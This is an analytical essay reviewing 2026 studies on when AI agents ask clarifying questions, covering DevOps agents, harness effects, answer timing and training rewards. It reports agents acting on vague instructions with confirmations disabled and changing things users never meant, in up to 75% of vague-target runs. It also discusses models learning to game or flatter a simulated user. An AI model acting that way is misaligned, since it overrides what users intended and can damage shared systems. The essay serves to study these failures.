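The value-of-information test makes an agent more careful as the stakes rise, so the flight assistant could choose a seat without asking but had to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) examined whether agents make this adjustment. They built 69 tasks from DevOps, the daily running of software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project's code or restarting a service. They based each task on a documented incident or on how a tool behaves. They worded each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread and can't be undone.

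Five agents attempted all 2,208 instructions with confirmation prompts switched off and nobody to answer questions. They combined three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4) with three harnesses (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex). Programs compared each system before and after the run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or more than it should have. A language model sorted the runs in which the agent took no action into asking, refusing and deferring (stopping at a plan or a trial run). A person agreed with its classification in 85 of 100 cases.

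The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Vagueness affected them somewhat more than whether the system was shared. They acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction named its target exactly and 59.5% when it said something like "the old one". With targets that vague, most of them should have stopped. When they acted on an exactly named target, they did only what the user intended in 67.9% of runs. When they acted on the vaguest targets, they did so in only 8.6% of runs and changed something the user hadn't meant in 75.1%.

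According to the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but these figures are only for runs in which the agent acted. The range across all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%.

Some insensitivity to damage is reasonable, because these averages include clear instructions, and an agent clearly told to restart a shared service should restart it. The agents also had to infer the danger from the wording alone. But if they had weighed the possible loss, they should have held back much more often when a vague instruction concerned a shared system, and the overall difference should have been larger than 1.5 points.

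Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when they can identify a specific question. An agent that finds three old branches can ask which one the user means, but danger alone doesn't indicate that a fact is missing. Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked slightly more often on shared systems, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%, though Ji and colleagues describe the rate as flat. The suitable question before a dangerous action is usually a request for confirmation, such as "This ticket is non-refundable. Shall I buy it?"

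The study covers mostly small or inexpensive models, and none of the leading models of autumn 2026. Huang and colleagues used more recent models, but not GPT-6 Astra or any from Anthropic or Google.

### Model or harness?

How often a model asks its user questions can depend on the harness it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the model asks more in Codex because that harness gives it a specific tool for asking the user, which makes asking an obvious option. They didn't test this by adding the tool to OpenCode or removing it from Codex.

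The harness seems to have affected whether the model stopped, as well as what it did after stopping. In OpenCode the model acted more often, in 57.5% of runs compared with about 48% in the other harness. It also deferred more often, in 25.7% of runs compared with 18.6%, so some of its questions may have turned into plans that it never carried out. The difference in deferrals partly supports the explanation that the model had the same doubts in both harnesses and only one let it express them.

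How often an agent asks also depends on the model. In OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs, while DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7%. Haiku also asked often in its other harness (44.5%).

Huang and colleagues found even larger contrasts. The larger DeepSeek V4 model asked in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and 3.0% in one called OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). Request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, but this was almost entirely because of NullClaw, and without it they varied more between models.

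So a test of a model in one harness is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. The sufficiency judgement depends on both the model and the harness, so whoever builds a flight assistant has to test the finished product. The harness is also easier to change than the model. Its designers can add a tool for asking questions, or require confirmation before any purchase regardless of what the model has concluded, as with the payment service that blocks a ticket until the user confirms it.

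### When an answer is still useful

An agent can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what a delay does. They reason that if C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact, and the agent can't undo them, then:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

If 60% of an agent's work so far depended on a wrong guess about the destination, learning the right destination is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. A missing goal should affect almost everything the agent does, so the value of learning it should fall quickly. A missing input, such as which file to use, affects only some steps, so the value of learning it should fall more slowly.

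To test this in May 2026, they took 84 tasks that each lacked some information. Without waiting for the agent to ask, they supplied the information in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the model usually needed for the task. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on three sets of tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on one of those sets. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

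| Tasks and missing information | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Short tool tasks, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Programming, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Programming, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
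| Programming, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In the short tool tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, the agent had to learn the goal almost immediately. After 30% of the work, information about the goal had lost about three quarters of its value. In programming tasks, this information was still useful near the end, probably because an agent can rewrite code.

In the programming tasks, even the latest answers led to better results than no answer, which contradicts the abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. In the short tasks, the clearest sign of harm is the fall from 0.33 to 0.25 for late information about inputs, a difference of about two cases in 28. The other cells are also small, with 12 to 31 cases each for programming. A third set of tasks, in a simulated workplace called TheAgentCompany, was so difficult that the effect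 of timing was hardly visible.

Agents waste more work when answers arrive late. In programming tasks, the number of actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the answer came later.

Gulati and colleagues then let three of the models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions in the simulated workplace. A simulated user supplied the missing information on request. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late about goals. Their conclusion is plausible, but it relies on the other two sets of tasks, because even early information about the goal brought no clear benefit in the workplace tasks. Sonnet also succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11%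 against 3%) while asking less. The study tested only models released in 2025, so it can't show whether newer ones choose better moments to ask.

But an agent can't ask everything at the start. Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the database, and the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. It had to begin the work before it could see most of what was missing. A flight assistant should settle the destination and the purpose of the trip before it searches. If it then finds a connection that involves a bus between terminals, it should ask about the bus before it pays.

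### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training can discourage questions, because a model that makes a lucky guess earns the same reward as one that checks. Trinh and colleagues rewarded the questions themselves when training Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

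On the request with five gaps, an agent that asks four questions and finds three gaps scores 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.4. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four gaps scores 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6.

In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.55 (0.3 + 0.25) and a miss loses 0.1, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. This threshold is the same whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous, so the reward doesn't train the model to adjust to the stakes, which the agents in the DevOps study failed to do. A designer could fix this by scaling the reward for each gap by the harm that missing it would cause. The reward also leaves never asking as a safe choice, because not asking earns zero and a failed question loses 0.1.

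Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Both precision and recall improved, and the models solved more tasks, even though the reward didn't depend on solving them. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, though by less. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, and didn't just pick up habits that suit databases or programming.

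The transfer is encouraging, but it may have a simpler explanation. Every task in both sets has three to five gaps, and the same simulated colleague answers the questions, so a model could do better on both by learning to ask roughly four specific questions per task. Ruling this out would require testing the trained model on tasks with nothing missing and checking that it asks no questions. There are also only 30 test tasks of each kind, so a single task changes the score by more than three points.

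Other methods teach the decision differently. Gulati and colleagues mention several:

- CaRT (2025) uses counterfactual training. The model sees pairs of similar conversations, in one of which it has enough information to stop and in the other of which it doesn't.
- CollabLLM (2025) uses simulated conversations to teach a model when to ask and when to answer.
- *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) uses a model that scores each step, instead of only the final result, to decide when an agent should request help.
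- PRISM (2026) learns when an unrequested intervention is worth its cost to the user.

Gulati and colleagues object that methods for learning whether to ask generally treat information as equally useful at any moment. Qiu and colleagues instead train a model to copy the guesses of an ideal Bayesian assistant. This trains the beliefs that the decision to ask depends on, but not the decision itself.

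### Learning to please a simulated user

A model that trains with a simulated user may learn what suits the simulation rather than a real user. In HiL-Bench, it is hard for the model to earn reward by flattering the simulated colleague, because the reward depends on a fixed list of gaps and not on whether anyone was satisfied. But the model can still learn which kinds of question the colleague accepts, and some of the colleague's rules are the opposite of what a real user would want.

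The colleague counts a broad question as irrelevant, as in Tang and colleagues' Ask2Decide test, so a model would lose 0.1 for asking "Is anything unusual about this trip?" The colleague also matches each question to at most one gap, so a model scores higher by asking two separate questions than by combining them, though a traveller would usually prefer a single message. It also rejects about 9% of good questions, which trains the model to avoid some questions it should ask.

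Real people may also not know the answer, or may leave out the part that matters, as the human operators in Tang and colleagues' study often did. A flat penalty of 0.1 also can't represent someone who is glad to answer a question one day and annoyed by the same question another day. A model trained only with a patient user who gives exact answers has had no practice in asking follow-up questions or recognizing when it should stop asking.

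If the simulated user rates the conversation instead, flattery is a greater risk. An agent might earn high ratings by asking questions that make it seem attentive, even if the answers never affect what it does. Rewarding the final result makes this less likely, if the result depends on what the user wanted and not on how pleased the user sounded. The best check is to test the trained agent with people who took no part in its training. Trinh and colleagues used the simulated colleague in all their tests.

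### What developers ask for, and what users do

Developers also give their models written guidance on unclear requests. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024 and since revised, told models to ask instead of guessing when a live user's request was markedly unclear, but by default not to ask when no user was present. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

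That last instruction resembles the value-of-information test because it links the decision to the possible loss. The DevOps study can't show whether the instruction works, since Haiku 4.5 came out in 2025, before this version.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes similar behaviour in that model. OpenAI claims that Astra works out minor details from context and asks only about matters that could affect the result. In Codex, it can ask the user a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, like the robot that makes the dough before it knows which pie to bake. Astra's 65% on HiL-Bench is consistent with an improvement over earlier models, but the test doesn't include routine gaps that the agent should fill by itself.

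Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, in everyday use, users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly because users were tired of approving things. The harness issues these prompts when the model proposes certain actions, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model itself decides to ask.

Prompts can be worthwhile even when users approve 93% of them. If each of the other 7% prevented a mistake, a prompt with a burden of 0.5 would be worthwhile whenever the average mistake lost the user more than about 7 units. A traveller would accept such a prompt before her assistant bought a non-refundable ticket, but not before it chose a seat. If she approves most prompts without reading them, though, some of the 93% are also mistakes, and the prompts protect her less than they appear to. Her assistant could measure their value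 better by logging how often it asked her something and how often her answer changed what it booked.
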